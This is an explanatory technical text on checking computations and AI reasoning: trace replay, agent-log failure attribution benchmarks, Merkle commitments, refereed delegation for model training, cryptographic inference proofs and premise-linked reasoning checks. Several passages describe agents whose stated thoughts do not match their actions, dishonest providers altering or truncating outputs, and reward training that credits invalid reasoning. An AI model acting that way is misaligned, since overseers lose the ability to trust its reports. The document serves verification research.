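A machine can check whether a rerun matches the trace. Checking the invariant during a run takes a lot of computation, so it is usually better to prove once that the loop preserves it. As for the last column, Hoare thought that the most important property of a program was whether it accomplished its user's intentions. Proof can help with that only if someone first writes the intentions down as assertions. In this example, the assertion would be that the answer is the day 3^13 days after Monday, which appears nowhere in the trace.

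### What a replay needs

`power_mod` depends on much less state than most programs. Besides the result, base and exponent, a judge needs only the modulus and the program's current position in the code.

To replay a run from the beginning, the judge needs the program, its inputs and the same versions of any libraries it uses. To start in the middle, the judge also needs the contents of memory at that point and any files the program has changed.

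Programs that use random numbers can usually be replayed too, because they generate the numbers with a fixed formula from a starting number called the seed. A judge who has the seed gets the same numbers in the same order. For a replay that starts in the middle, the saved state must also include the generator's current position. If the original program had already drawn 5,000 numbers, a generator restarted from the seed would supply the first number again instead of the 5,001st.

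Rerunning a program can also give different results if the machine's arithmetic is different. Hoare imagines a computer whose largest whole number is 3. Depending on its design, adding 1 to 3 might stop the program, give 3 again or wrap round to 0. He suggests that a proof relying on one of these behaviours should list it as a precondition, and a trace should also record which one it relies on. Calculations with decimals can also differ slightly between machines, so two parties comparing states by their hashes may find a mismatch even if both ran the program correctly.

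Input from outside the program is the hardest part of a run to reproduce. Suppose a program converts €250 into dollars. It requests the exchange rate from a currency service, receives 1.10 and reports $275. When a judge runs the program again the next day, it receives 1.12 and reports $280. The results differ, although neither run contains a mistake.

Recording the replies solves this problem. During the original run, a recorder sits between the program and the outside world, passes on each request, and stores the requests and replies in order. During the replay, the recorder stops requests from leaving the judge's computer and compares each one with the stored request. If they match, the recorder gives the program the stored reply, and the judge gets 250 × 1.10 = 275. If they differ, for example because the program requests the rate for pounds instead, the replay stops. Blocking the requests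 also prevents the replay from repeating actions such as sending an email or a payment. The recorder must also store readings of the computer's clock and supply them during the replay.

A recorded reply shows the judge what the program does if the rate is 1.10. It doesn't prove that the service sent that rate, or that the rate was correct. A dishonest producer could write 1.30 into the file, and the replay would give $325 without an error. To rule this out, the judge needs outside evidence, such as a digital signature from the service or a published table of past rates.

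Many agents call a language model over a network, so the model is often an outside service too. A recorder can store the model's text like any other reply. Replaying the run then confirms that the surrounding program followed the instructions in that text, but it does not check the model's decision.

### Grounding a model's reasoning in real runs

In 2022, Gao, Madaan and colleagues introduced program-aided language models. The model writes a short program instead of doing the calculation in prose, and an interpreter runs it. This removes arithmetic slips and lets the judge rerun the program. The model can still misinterpret the question and write the wrong program.

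*VeryTrace* starts with reasoning that a model has written in prose. A second model translates it into a small formal language, in which "compute x = 2 × 15" becomes `COMPUTE(x, "2 * 15", deps=[...])`. The `deps` list contains the earlier results that the step uses. If a step fails, the verifier produces an error report, which the first model uses to repair its reasoning.

*Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (2025) works in the opposite direction and produces the written reasoning from a real run. A language model rewrites the execution trace as a person might think it through, keeping the exact values. The step from (3, 4, 3) to (5, 2, 1) might become "the exponent 3 is odd, so I multiply 3 by 4, and 12 leaves remainder 5". The text then serves as training data for other models.

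A full trace can be very long and mostly uninteresting. *The Imitation Game* (2026) therefore adds a few probes to the program at points where the values mean something to a reader. The probes read values without changing them, so the program behaves as it did before. One run produces the correct answer and the intermediate values that a model uses to write the explanation.

The usual way of training reasoning models gives no such assurance. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that developers mostly reward reasoning that ends in the right answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, was rewarded for correct answers and proper formatting, regardless of what its reasoning contained. Under this method, the derivation that wrongly replaced (3, 4, 3) with (3, 1, 3) and still reached 3 would earn the full reward for its answer.

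Training on real traces should help with this, but the guarantee covers only the training text. When the trained model answers a new question, it writes text that looks like a trace, but no program has run. The guarantee extends to the new answer only if the model writes a program and a judge runs it.

### What an agent's log leaves out

An AI agent's log looks a lot like a program's execution trace. It lists the agent's tool calls, and often the replies, in order. But a language model rather than code determines the agent's next step, and the log doesn't record the reason for the model's choice.

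Many logs include "thoughts" that the model writes before each call, but the thoughts and the actions may not match. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent announces that it will call its search agent with a detailed task, but the code it writes only prints the task, so no search takes place. A replay would reproduce this fault, so a judge has to compare the thought with the code to notice it.

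*TRAIL* consists of 148 agent logs from research and bug-fixing tasks. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging marked 841 errors in them, nearly six per log. Some errors are easy to find, such as a service refusing a request because the agent has sent too many. Others produce no error message, such as when the agent chooses an unsuitable tool, misreads a tool's output or drifts from its goal. Deshpande and colleagues say that a misunderstanding of the task is particularly hard to detect in a long log, because the judge has to follow the agent's whole path. The best model they tested was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, now well out of date, which scored 11% when it had to give both the type and the location of the errors.

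Missing replies also make failures harder to diagnose. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the log-halving experiment described earlier, built the Who&When collection from 184 failures of 127 agent systems. When an agent had searched the web without success, the annotators had to open its browser history and visit the websites themselves to determine whether the information was missing from a page or the agent had overlooked it. If a page has changed since the run, only a recording of it can show which happened.

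### Who or what caused the failure?

For each log in Who&When, experts named the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error. Three of them spent about 84 hours on this, or 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best scores from language models of the time were 53.5% for finding the agent and 14.2% for finding the step.

Identifying the decisive error is hard partly because its definition is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues define it as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, which rightly excludes harmless mistakes. But the definition also assumes that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which can mean two things.

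Suppose an agent is looking up a town's population. At step 2 it misspells the town's name, but the search engine finds the right town anyway. At step 9 it copies a number from the wrong column. If correcting step 2 means that every later action becomes correct too, the corrected run succeeds, and the harmless misspelling counts as the decisive error. If correcting step 2 changes only the consequences of the misspelling, the mistake at step 9 remains and is the decisive one. But under this second interpretation, a log with two unrelated fatal mistakes has no decisive error, because fixing either one leaves the other in place.

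An experiment could settle many of these cases. A judge would change one action, let the agent continue from there and see whether it succeeds. The recorded replies would cover only the run before the change, since the agent might make new requests after it. The agent might also behave differently each time, so the judge would need several runs.

Liu and colleagues published a much larger collection, Who&When Pro, in 2026. According to *ReCast* (2026), they started with successful runs, introduced one error into each and kept the runs that then failed, so they know where each fault is. The collection contains 12,326 failed runs with 18 kinds of error.

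*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes this collection's single-agent logs because models' performance on them is "nearly saturated". The improvement on 14.2% may not all reflect better checking, because introducing an error can leave a pattern that reveals its location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined the logs from one system in the collection, an agent that plays text games. In these logs, the agent's reasoning stops after the introduced error, so picking the last step that contains reasoning finds the fault 99.7% of the time, without checking what the agent did. The audit recommends also scoring judges on the logs where such a shortcut gives the wrong answer.

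Scores on such logs are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would find the faults that agents make by themselves. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) still describes the performance of directly prompted models as poor. It examines whether they lack the ability or have information about the fault that they fail to express. *DeFA* (2026) tests eight methods and also reports how often each comes within one or three steps of the labelled error. A near miss is more useful to a developer who will read that part of the log anyway than to a judge who has to show that a particular step is wrong.

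The task in all of these tests is to find the step that went wrong, but sometimes the agent did nothing wrong. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs of agents that use tools and found that the agent's behaviour hadn't caused 12 of them. The study removed those 12 before testing its method, so its scores don't show how often a judge would blame an agent for a failure it didn't cause.

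## The case for committing to states before they are questioned

A judge who reruns part of a trace has to get the recorded states from the producer, and a dishonest producer can choose them after hearing which part the judge wants. Suppose the producer falsely claims that 3^13 mod 7 is 5. If the judge asks about the step from state 3 to state 4, the producer sends (3, 4, 3) and (5, 2, 1). If the judge asks about the step from state 4 to state 5, the producer sends (6, 2, 1) and (5, 4, 0). Both steps follow the rule, but they use different versions of state 4, and a judge who asks about only one step never sees both.

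To prevent this, the producer has to commit to every state before the judge asks about any of them.

### Hashes and Merkle trees

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns an input of any length into a 256-bit value, and even the smallest change to the input gives a completely different value. A hash can serve as a commitment because nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash, a property called collision resistance. A producer who has published the hash of (6, 2, 1) therefore can't later claim that it was the hash of (5, 2, 1). Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, put an attacker's chance of finding two such inputs at no more than t²/2^n, where t is the attacker's running time and n is the length of the hash in bits. With 2^80 units of time and a 256-bit hash, the chance is at most one in 2^96.

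The hash doesn't reveal the state directly, but a judge could find a state this small by trying all 7 × 7 × 14 = 686 combinations of result, base and exponent. A producer who wants to keep the state secret appends a long random number to it before hashing and reveals the number along with the state.

Publishing a million hashes would be cumbersome, so the producer combines them in a Merkle tree. Each leaf is the hash of one state, and each value above the leaves is the hash of the two values below it. With eight states, the tree looks like this:

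```
                 root
            /            \
        h1234            h5678
       /     \          /     \
     h12     h34      h56     h78
    /  \    /  \     /  \    /  \
   h1  h2  h3  h4   h5  h6  h7  h8
```

The producer publishes only the root. To open state 4, the producer sends the state with h3, h12 and h5678. The judge hashes the state to get h4, combines it with h3 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result equals the published root, the state is the one the producer committed to at position 4.

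Opening a state takes one hash per level of the tree. A tree over 2^20 states (about a million) has 20 levels, so the judge needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

With a published root, the producer in the example has to settle on one version of state 4, and then one of the two steps around it breaks the rule. But the commitment doesn't make a state correct, since (5, 2, 1), (6, 2, 1) and a page of random characters can all be hashed. The producer can also build the tree from random values instead of hashes, and the judge will discover this only by asking for a state that the producer can't supply.

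Real programs also have far larger states than three numbers. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, describe how a judge can check one instruction without receiving the machine's whole memory. The producer builds a Merkle tree over the memory at each state and lists every word the instruction reads or writes, along with the hashes that connect that word to the root. The judge checks the words against the root, executes the instruction and computes the new root from the same hashes. If the memory holds 2^30 words, an instruction that reads two words and writes one needs about 90 hashes.

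### Two providers and a referee

If two providers run the same program and disagree about its result, their commitments let a referee find the disputed step without receiving either trace. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published a protocol for this in 2013, called "refereed delegation". It uses the halving search between two rival runs described earlier, but the referee compares hashes instead of states.

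In the running example, provider A has the correct run and provider B has the faulty one. Their hashes match for state 3 and differ for state 4. The referee asks A to send state 3, confirms that (3, 4, 3) has the agreed hash, and applies the rule once. The result's hash matches the one A sent for state 4, so A wins.

For a run of 2^40 steps, about a trillion, the referee needs around 40 rounds of questions and still recomputes only one step. If the hashes of the two final states match, there is no dispute and the referee does nothing more.

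An honest provider always wins such a dispute, because the recomputed step matches the hash that the honest provider sent. But the guarantee holds only if at least one provider is honest. If both send 5, the referee sees no dispute and accepts 5. The referee can also settle a dispute correctly and still accept a wrong answer. Suppose both providers give the same wrong state 2, (2, 2, 6), and B makes another mistake at the last step. The referee narrows the dispute to the last step and correctly rules for A, whose answer of 2 is also wrong.

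Kong and colleagues use payments instead of assuming honesty. Two providers who agree each receive a modest fee. If they disagree, the winner of the dispute receives a much larger fee and the loser receives nothing. If both plan to send the same made-up answer, each therefore has a reason to betray the other by doing the computation properly and collecting the larger fee. This works only if they can't make a binding agreement to share the money afterwards, so it offers no protection if one company secretly owns both.

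A liar may also use many false identities. An honest provider who faces 1,000 of them one after another must go through 1,000 disputes. Nehab and Teixeira arrange the disputes as a tournament, which reduces this to about ten rounds but requires more hashing at the start.

The referee can sometimes settle questions that computation can't answer. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) consider a referee who wants to know which of two models predicts protein interactions better, when checking a single prediction requires a laboratory experiment. In the simplest version of their method, the referee picks a random sample of proteins, and the providers of both models report the experimental results for them. If the reports differ, the referee carries out only one of the disputed experiments and accepts all the results from the provider who reported that one correctly. Again,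 at least one provider has to be honest.

### Verde and the training of neural networks

Training a neural network is a long computation that a customer may well pay someone else to do. In each training step, the model processes some examples and the optimiser adjusts the model's weights. The state of the computation consists of the weights and the optimiser's data, which help determine how far each weight moves next. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, February 2025) adapted refereed delegation to neural network training.

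The first obstacle is the size of the states. On an Apple M3 processor, hashing the weights and optimiser data took about 2.5 seconds for a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters and about 15 seconds for one with 8 billion. That is too slow to repeat after every training step, so Verde's providers save checkpoints at wide intervals and fill in the states between them only if there is a dispute.

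Suppose a training run has 8,000 steps and each of two providers saves 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. The referee compares the two lists of 20 hashes and finds the first difference. Both providers then rerun the 400 steps leading up to it, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps, and the referee finds the first difference in the new hashes. Finally, they rerun the 20 steps leading up to that difference, saving a checkpoint at every step, and the referee compares those hashes to find the disputed step. Each provider has rerun 420 steps, or 5.25% of the run.

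In general, N checkpoints per level require repeating a fraction 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … of the run, which is under 6% for N = 20 and under 1.1% for N = 100. Using more checkpoints reduces the repeated computation but takes more storage. Arun and colleagues estimate that storing the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model takes a few hundred gigabytes with 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes with 100.

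A single training step is still too much work for a referee with an ordinary computer. But it consists of many smaller operators, such as matrix multiplications, so the referee narrows the dispute further. For each operator, the providers record what it does, which operators it is connected to, and the hashes of the numbers that go in and come out. The checkpoint hash that a provider sent earlier is the root of a Merkle tree over these records, so the provider can't change them now. The referee looks for the first record on which the providers differ:

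- If they disagree about the operator or its connections, the referee looks at the customer's definition of the model.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to its source. A provider who says that it is a weight from the last checkpoint has to open it from that checkpoint's Merkle tree. If it came from an earlier operator, both providers have already agreed on that operator's output.
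- If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee recomputes the operator.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources that it takes to run the model.

### Making honest providers agree

All of this assumes two honest providers produce exactly the same numbers, but on GPUs they often don't. Computers round each floating-point calculation, so the order of additions matters. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits long sums among many processors, and different GPUs split them differently. A difference in the last digit changes the whole hash, so the referee would find a disputed operator between two honest providers and rule against one of them.

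Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that performs floating-point operations in the same order on every GPU. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum. RepOps can compute different entries in parallel, but it adds the terms of each entry in a fixed order.

This makes the GPU less efficient, and the paper's figures for the slowdown don't quite agree. Its introduction gives less than 30% for large matrix products, but it measured about 35% on an Nvidia T4 and 60–70% on an RTX 3090. For the Llama model of about 1 billion parameters, inference (running the finished model) was 58% slower on a 40 GB A100, and training was 67% slower. On the much smaller T4, the slowdowns were 218% for inference and 374% for training. For the 8-billion-parameter model on an 80 GB A100, they were 98% for inference and 126% for fine-tuning. RepOps also supported only 32-bit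 arithmetic on a single GPU, whereas companies train large models on many GPUs and mostly at lower precision.

Reproducible arithmetic seems to have come to require much less overhead since then. Thinking Machines and DeepSeek both use deterministic software for production training. Thinking Machines reports 5% overhead, and DeepSeek describes its own as minimal. These figures don't directly replace those for RepOps, because getting the same result twice on one type of GPU is easier than getting it on two different types.

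Another solution is to avoid floating-point numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) converts language models to use only whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order. The conversion changes the model slightly. For Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Two converted Qwen3 models stayed within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A job with 4,096 tokens took 1.86 seconds, compared with about 1.1 seconds for the 8-bit floating-point version in widely used software.

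### One provider and no rival

Often there is no second provider, for example because only one company has the weights of a closed model. The judge can still open random steps from the committed trace, but a provider who alters only one step will probably escape detection.

Spot checks take very little computation, however. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of Llama-2-7B in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens those along a path through the network. A full cryptographic proof of the same model's output, using zkLLM, took 388 seconds. But with the spot check, the judge has to assume that the opened values would look noticeably different if the provider had cheated. That assumption may be reasonable if the provider swaps in a cheaper model, but it is much less so if the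 provider changes a single value away from the path.

Around 1990, complexity theorists found a way to catch even a single fault with a few random checks. They rewrote proofs in a highly redundant form, so that any supposed proof of a false statement contains errors throughout. A judge who reads a few random places in such a probabilistically checkable proof will very likely find an error. The producer can commit to the rewritten proof with a Merkle tree and open only the places the judge picks. The result is a succinct proof, which is much shorter than the computation it covers.

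The running example shows how one fault can spread. For each step of the faulty run, take the difference between the result that the producer gave and the result that the rule gives. These errors are 0, 0, 1 and 0, because the third step produced 6 instead of 5. The judge picks a random number r and considers the sum

error 1 + error 2 × r + error 3 × r² + error 4 × r³

mod a prime number such as 101. Here the sum is r², which is 0 only if r is 0. So 100 of the 101 possible choices of r reveal the fault, while checking one random step finds it a quarter of the time. For n steps, the sum is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, and unless every error is 0, at most n − 1 values of r make it 0. With 10,000 steps and a prime of about 2.1 billion, like the one that Solberg uses, fewer than one choice in 200,000 would hide the fault.

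But the judge doesn't know the errors, and a dishonest producer will claim that the sum is 0. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that many proof systems handle this with the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about 2^n terms to a claim about one number in n rounds.

Suppose r is 10. Mod 101, the four terms are 0, 0, 100 and 0, so their true total is 100, but the producer has claimed a total of 0. The judge asks for the totals of the first and second halves of the list. The true totals are 0 and 100, but to match its earlier claim, the producer needs two numbers that add to 0 mod 101, such as 1 and 100.

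The judge then picks another random number, x = 5, and the producer has to fold the list in half. A term a in the first half and its counterpart b in the second half become (1 − x)a + xb. The judge combines the two claimed totals in the same way and gets −4 × 1 + 5 × 100 = 496, or 92 mod 101. This should be the total of the folded list, but its terms are 96 and 0, which add up to 96. The producer now has to defend a false total for a list half as long. In the next round, the producer claims that the halves are 92 and 0, and the judge picks x = 7.

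| | Terms | True total | Claimed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0, 0, 100, 0 | 100 | 0 |
| After folding with x = 5 | 96, 0 | 96 | 92 |
| After folding with x = 7 | 30 | 30 | 54 |

Each round lets a lie turn into the truth for at most one value of x, because the true and claimed totals are two different straight lines and such lines cross at most once. In the first round they cross at x = 1. After the last round, the judge compares the claimed 54 with the real value, 30, and catches the producer. A list of a million terms takes 20 rounds. (In real systems the terms are more complicated, and the producer sends curves instead of straight lines.)

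The judge has to get the real value from the producer's commitment. That value combines all the original terms, so opening a few states in an ordinary Merkle tree isn't enough. The producer therefore encodes the data before hashing it. For instance, a line through 3 and 5 continues to 7 and 9, so the data 3, 5 can be encoded as 3, 5, 7, 9. Changing the 5 to a 6 gives 3, 6, 9, 12, which differs in three of the four positions. Solberg's code doubles the length of the data in a similar way, and any two different inputs then differ in more than half of their encoded positions. The chance that twenty random positions all miss the difference is less than one in a million.

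Calculating mod a prime can itself hide an error. In the example, an error of exactly 101 would count as 0, so Solberg has to prove for every operation that the numbers stay too small for this to happen.

The Fiat–Shamir method lets the producer generate the questions without the judge present. The producer calculates each "random" number as a hash of everything committed so far, so changing the data also changes the questions. Anyone can check the finished proof later.

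### What proofs cost in 2026

Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that producing a cryptographic proof took at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation being proved, but this is no longer true for running language models. Solberg's prover took 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents of rented GPU time to prove a run of 4,096 tokens on Qwen2.5-32B.

In November 2026, Anthropic released a similar system called FlashProve, which it tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), citing Anthropic's paper, reports that an earlier system needed 14.3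 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model.

The table compares the total computation with that of one ordinary run. The first row covers the case where two providers both use RepOps on an A100 and no dispute arises.

| Method | Computation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refereed delegation | Llama model of about 1 billion parameters | about 3 times |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B, inference | 17–21 times |
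| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, inference | 41–50 times |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, inference | 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load |
| VeriLoRA | one fine-tuning step, 3–13 billion parameters | about 1,000 times |

Sable's figures are relative to Solberg's own whole-number software. Compared with the faster 8-bit floating-point version, the factor for Qwen2.5-32B is about 90. Proving an inference therefore now takes roughly 100 times as much computing as running it, and using a second provider is still far cheaper where one is available.

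Proofs of training are less advanced. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA takes two to four minutes to prove a single step that adjusts only a small add-on to the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids proving every step. Its proof covers only one evaluation of the finished model, so the work required doesn't depend on how many steps the training took. An auditor learns how well the model performs on chosen inputs, but not whether the developer trained it as promised.

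Checking the proofs is manageable. The judge needs 19 seconds on one processor core to check Solberg's 135 MiB proof of 4,096 tokens, and about 21 seconds to check a 19 MB FlashProve proof. However, each of Solberg's proofs reveals some information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a closed model. FlashProve hides the weights, but it handles only 1,024 tokens at a time.

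The judge also has to know what each proof covers. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the token that the model rates most likely to come next. An optional setting covers every token of a reply, but Solberg points out that a reply the provider has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. Solberg's proofs include the rule for when the model stops, so they would expose the cut. Both systems prove the output of a whole-number version of the model, so a provider who serves customers the floating-point original may give them text that differs from the proven output.

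### When the committed state is a sentence

Authors can hash sentences as easily as numbers. This stops them from quietly rewording a claim after someone challenges it, though they can still change what they say the words mean.

Take a short argument about the functions x, x², x³ and so on, for x between 0 and 1. The author commits to two claims:

1. These continuous functions converge to a function f.
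2. Therefore f is continuous.

If the judge questions the first claim, the author says that "converge" means that the values settle down at each x separately. The first claim is then true, because the values approach 0 when x is less than 1 and stay at 1 when x is 1. If the judge questions the second claim instead, the author says that "converge" means that the functions approach f at a common rate for all x. The second claim does follow from that definition. But f jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1, so the conclusion is false. This is the same trick the producer used with two versions of state 4, except that here the committed text stays the same.

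Refereed delegation doesn't carry over to sentences either. "m is odd" and "m is not even" have different hashes, so a referee who compares two sound proofs by hash will find a disagreement at the first sentence where the wording differs. If two writers use the same sentence but understand it differently, the hashes match and the referee looks for the dispute in the wrong place. Even when the referee finds a disputed step, usually no program can recompute it.

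The author can remove the ambiguity in this example by committing to a definition along with the claim. Suppose the definition requires that for every ε > 0 there is an N such that every function after the Nth lies within ε of f at all values of x. The judge can then reject the first claim, because however large N is, a later function takes the value 1/2 at some x just below 1, where f is 0.

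## The case for written claims with their premises attached

Most arguments that people need to check don't come from a program, and no formal language covers their subject. For example, a court decides whether a tenant received reasonable notice, and a doctor decides whether a trial on younger patients applies to an older one. Readers can still check this kind of written reasoning one claim at a time if the author lists, beside each claim, the earlier claims and outside sources it depends on.

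*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) gives a small legal example. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. Under the rules, a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies for benefits, so Charlie qualifies in 2023. The logic is easy, so an opposing lawyer would ask whether the limit is really 21 and whether Charlie really lives with Bob. If the claim cites the paragraph of the rules and the record of Charlie's address, the lawyer can look both up in a few minutes without learning any notation.

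In law, medicine and much of research, people probably disagree about premises more often than about logic, and a list of premises helps them find the ones they dispute. They can also divide the work, so that a doctor checks a clinical premise and a statistician checks a numerical one. If legislators later lower an age limit that serves as a premise, anyone can follow the links and recheck only the conclusions that depended on it.

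### One step written twice

The third step of the repeated-squaring example goes from (3, 4, 3) to (5, 2, 1). An author in a hurry might write:

> Continuing as before, we get a result of 5, a base of 2 and an exponent of 1.

A judge who takes this literally looks at the step just before. There the exponent was 6, which is even, so the result stayed the same. Doing that again would give a result of 3. The author actually meant the first step, where the exponent was odd, but the judge has to go back and work that out. With premises attached, the same step reads:

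> Claim 4: after the third step, the result is 5, the base is 2 and the exponent is 1. This rests on claim 3 (after the second step, the result is 3, the base is 4 and the exponent is 3) and on the rule (if the exponent is odd, multiply the result by the base, mod 7; then, in every case, square the base, mod 7, and halve the exponent, rounding down). The exponent 3 is odd, so the new result is 3 × 4 = 12, which is 5 mod 7. The new base is 4 × 4 = 16, which is 2 mod 7. The new exponent is half of 3, rounded down, which is 1.

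The judge can now check claim 4 without reading anything else. If the author had squared the base too early and written 6, the judge would see the conflict with the rule at once. The disadvantage is length, and few authors would write a whole derivation this way by hand.

### From structured proofs to labelled steps

Leslie Lamport's *How to Write a Proof* (1993) argues for a version of this format. In a structured proof, every step has a number, and its justification cites the steps and assumptions it uses. If a step isn't obvious, the author proves it in numbered steps one level down. Readers can stop at whatever level satisfies them. Lamport's main argument is that this structure makes it much harder to prove false statements.

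Machine learning researchers began checking individual steps for a different reason. Their models often reached right answers by wrong reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human ratings of individual steps in solutions written by a model. They used these ratings to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. When used to choose among many solutions to each problem in a set of competition problems, it picked a correct one for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a model trained only on final answers.

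Judging the whole solution requires combining these scores. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes taking either the lowest score or the average. If nine steps score 0.99 and one scores 0.1, the lowest score is 0.1, but the average is 0.90, which hides the one bad step that invalidates the derivation.

Lightman's labellers recorded whether each step was right, but not which earlier steps it used. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) added that information with a format called "natural program". The model assigns a number to each fact in the question and cites the numbers of the premises it uses at each step, much as writers of Lamport-style proofs do. A second call to a language model then checks one step at a time against its cited premises. This caught invented facts and bad logic, but not always. In one case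 the checker accepted values that had no basis in the question, wrongly treating them as derived from values that did.

### Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains

Natural program works only if the producer writes in the required format. Mukherjee and colleagues instead take a finished solution in ordinary prose and have a language model find the premises. They call the result a Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chain, or PARC.

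Let P be a set of earlier steps, and let F(s | P) equal 1 if a judge can verify step s from P alone and 0 if not. P is the set of premises for s if it meets two conditions:

- Verifiability: F(s | P) = 1.
- Minimality: if anyone removes a single step from P, F becomes 0.

For claim 4, the set containing claim 3 and the rule meets both conditions. The set would no longer be minimal if it also included claim 2, and the judge could not verify claim 4 without the rule. "Verify" has to mean that the judge can determine whether the step is right, since no premises would make a faulty step true.

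A step can have more than one minimal set of premises. The claim that 3^13 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 follows from the final state and the fact that every step preserves result × base^exponent mod 7. It also follows from 3^13 = 1,594,323 and a long division. Both sets are minimal, so the definition can't determine which one the author had in mind.

Mukherjee and colleagues tried two ways of finding premises. In the aggregative method, the model is given the question and every step so far, and lists all the premises of the next step in one reply. In the dyadic method, the model is given one earlier step at a time and classifies it as a premise or not. A ten-step solution takes ten queries with the aggregative method and 45 with the dyadic method, yet the dyadic method gave worse results. With GPT-4o on correct solutions to school problems, precision (the share of listed premises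 that were real) was 89% with the aggregative method and 75% with the dyadic method. In the dyadic method, the model tended to include premises of premises, which the step used only indirectly.

Once the premises are in place, the algorithm looks for errors in three stages:

1. A model examines each step by itself for mathematical mistakes, such as 3 × 4 = 13.
2. The model sees each step with only its premises, and decides whether the step is consistent with them.
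3. A program follows the links between steps. If a step passed both checks but one of its premises is wrong, the program marks it as an accumulation error.

Accumulation errors matter most when a derivation has branches. Suppose that someone working out the weekday 3^13 days after Monday writes four claims:

| Claim | Premises | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 3^13 leaves remainder 5 when divided by 7 | the faulty run | error |
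| 2. Today is Monday | the question | correct |
| 3. Weekdays repeat every seven days | common knowledge | correct |
| 4. The day will be Saturday | claims 1, 2 and 3 | accumulation error |

The usual labelling convention treats everything after the first error as incorrect, which would include claims 2 and 3. With the links, the author can see that only claims 1 and 4 need repair, and that claim 4 needs no new reasoning once the remainder is corrected.

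### How well models find premises and errors

To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues built PERL, a dataset of 607 solutions to school and competition problems. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the solutions. About a third reached the right answer and a third the wrong one. The remaining third were correct solutions in which GPT-4o planted an error and adjusted the later steps to match. OpenAI's o1-preview then labelled the premises and errors. The researchers checked 71 of its annotations by hand and disagreed with four on premises and five on errors, so around 7% of the error labels may be wrong. Of the 3,639 steps, 764 contained an error of their own and 741 were accumulation errors.

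Recall, the share of real premises that the model finds, matters most here. An extra premise only gives the judge more to read, but a missing one can make a sound step impossible to verify. Llama 3.1 70B found 96–98% of the premises, and GPT-4o found 90–94%. A typical solution has about 11 premise links, so even a model that finds each one with probability 0.9, independently, finds all of them only 31% of the time. With a probability of 0.97, it finds all of them 72% of the time.

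The next table gives the average accuracy in classifying steps as correct, wrong in themselves or accumulation errors. "All steps" means the model saw the whole solution so far, and "premises" means it used the PARC method with premises it had found itself.

| Model | School problems, all steps | School problems, premises | Competition problems, all steps | Competition problems, premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
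| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 64.5% | 60.2% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4% | 81.9% | 69.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63.1% | 80.6% | 67.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 68.5% | 79.8% | 66.5% | 76.5% |

Mukherjee and colleagues summarise the gain as 6 to 16 points, but results across all their models and problem sets ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 17. The method helped most with accumulation errors. In wrong solutions to school problems, GPT-4o recognised 13% of these errors when it read everything and 45% when it was given the premises.

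Part of that improvement comes from dividing the work. The baseline requires the model to choose among all the error types in one reply, while in PARC the model answers two narrower questions and a program works out the accumulation errors from the links. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from hiding irrelevant steps.

The method also raises more false alarms. For Llama 3.1 70B on competition problems, accuracy on the steps of solutions with right answers fell from 96% to 78%. If those mistakes were independent, a sound seven-step solution would pass about 76% of the time under the old method and 17% under the new one. GPT-4o's accuracy fell less, from 99% to 92%.

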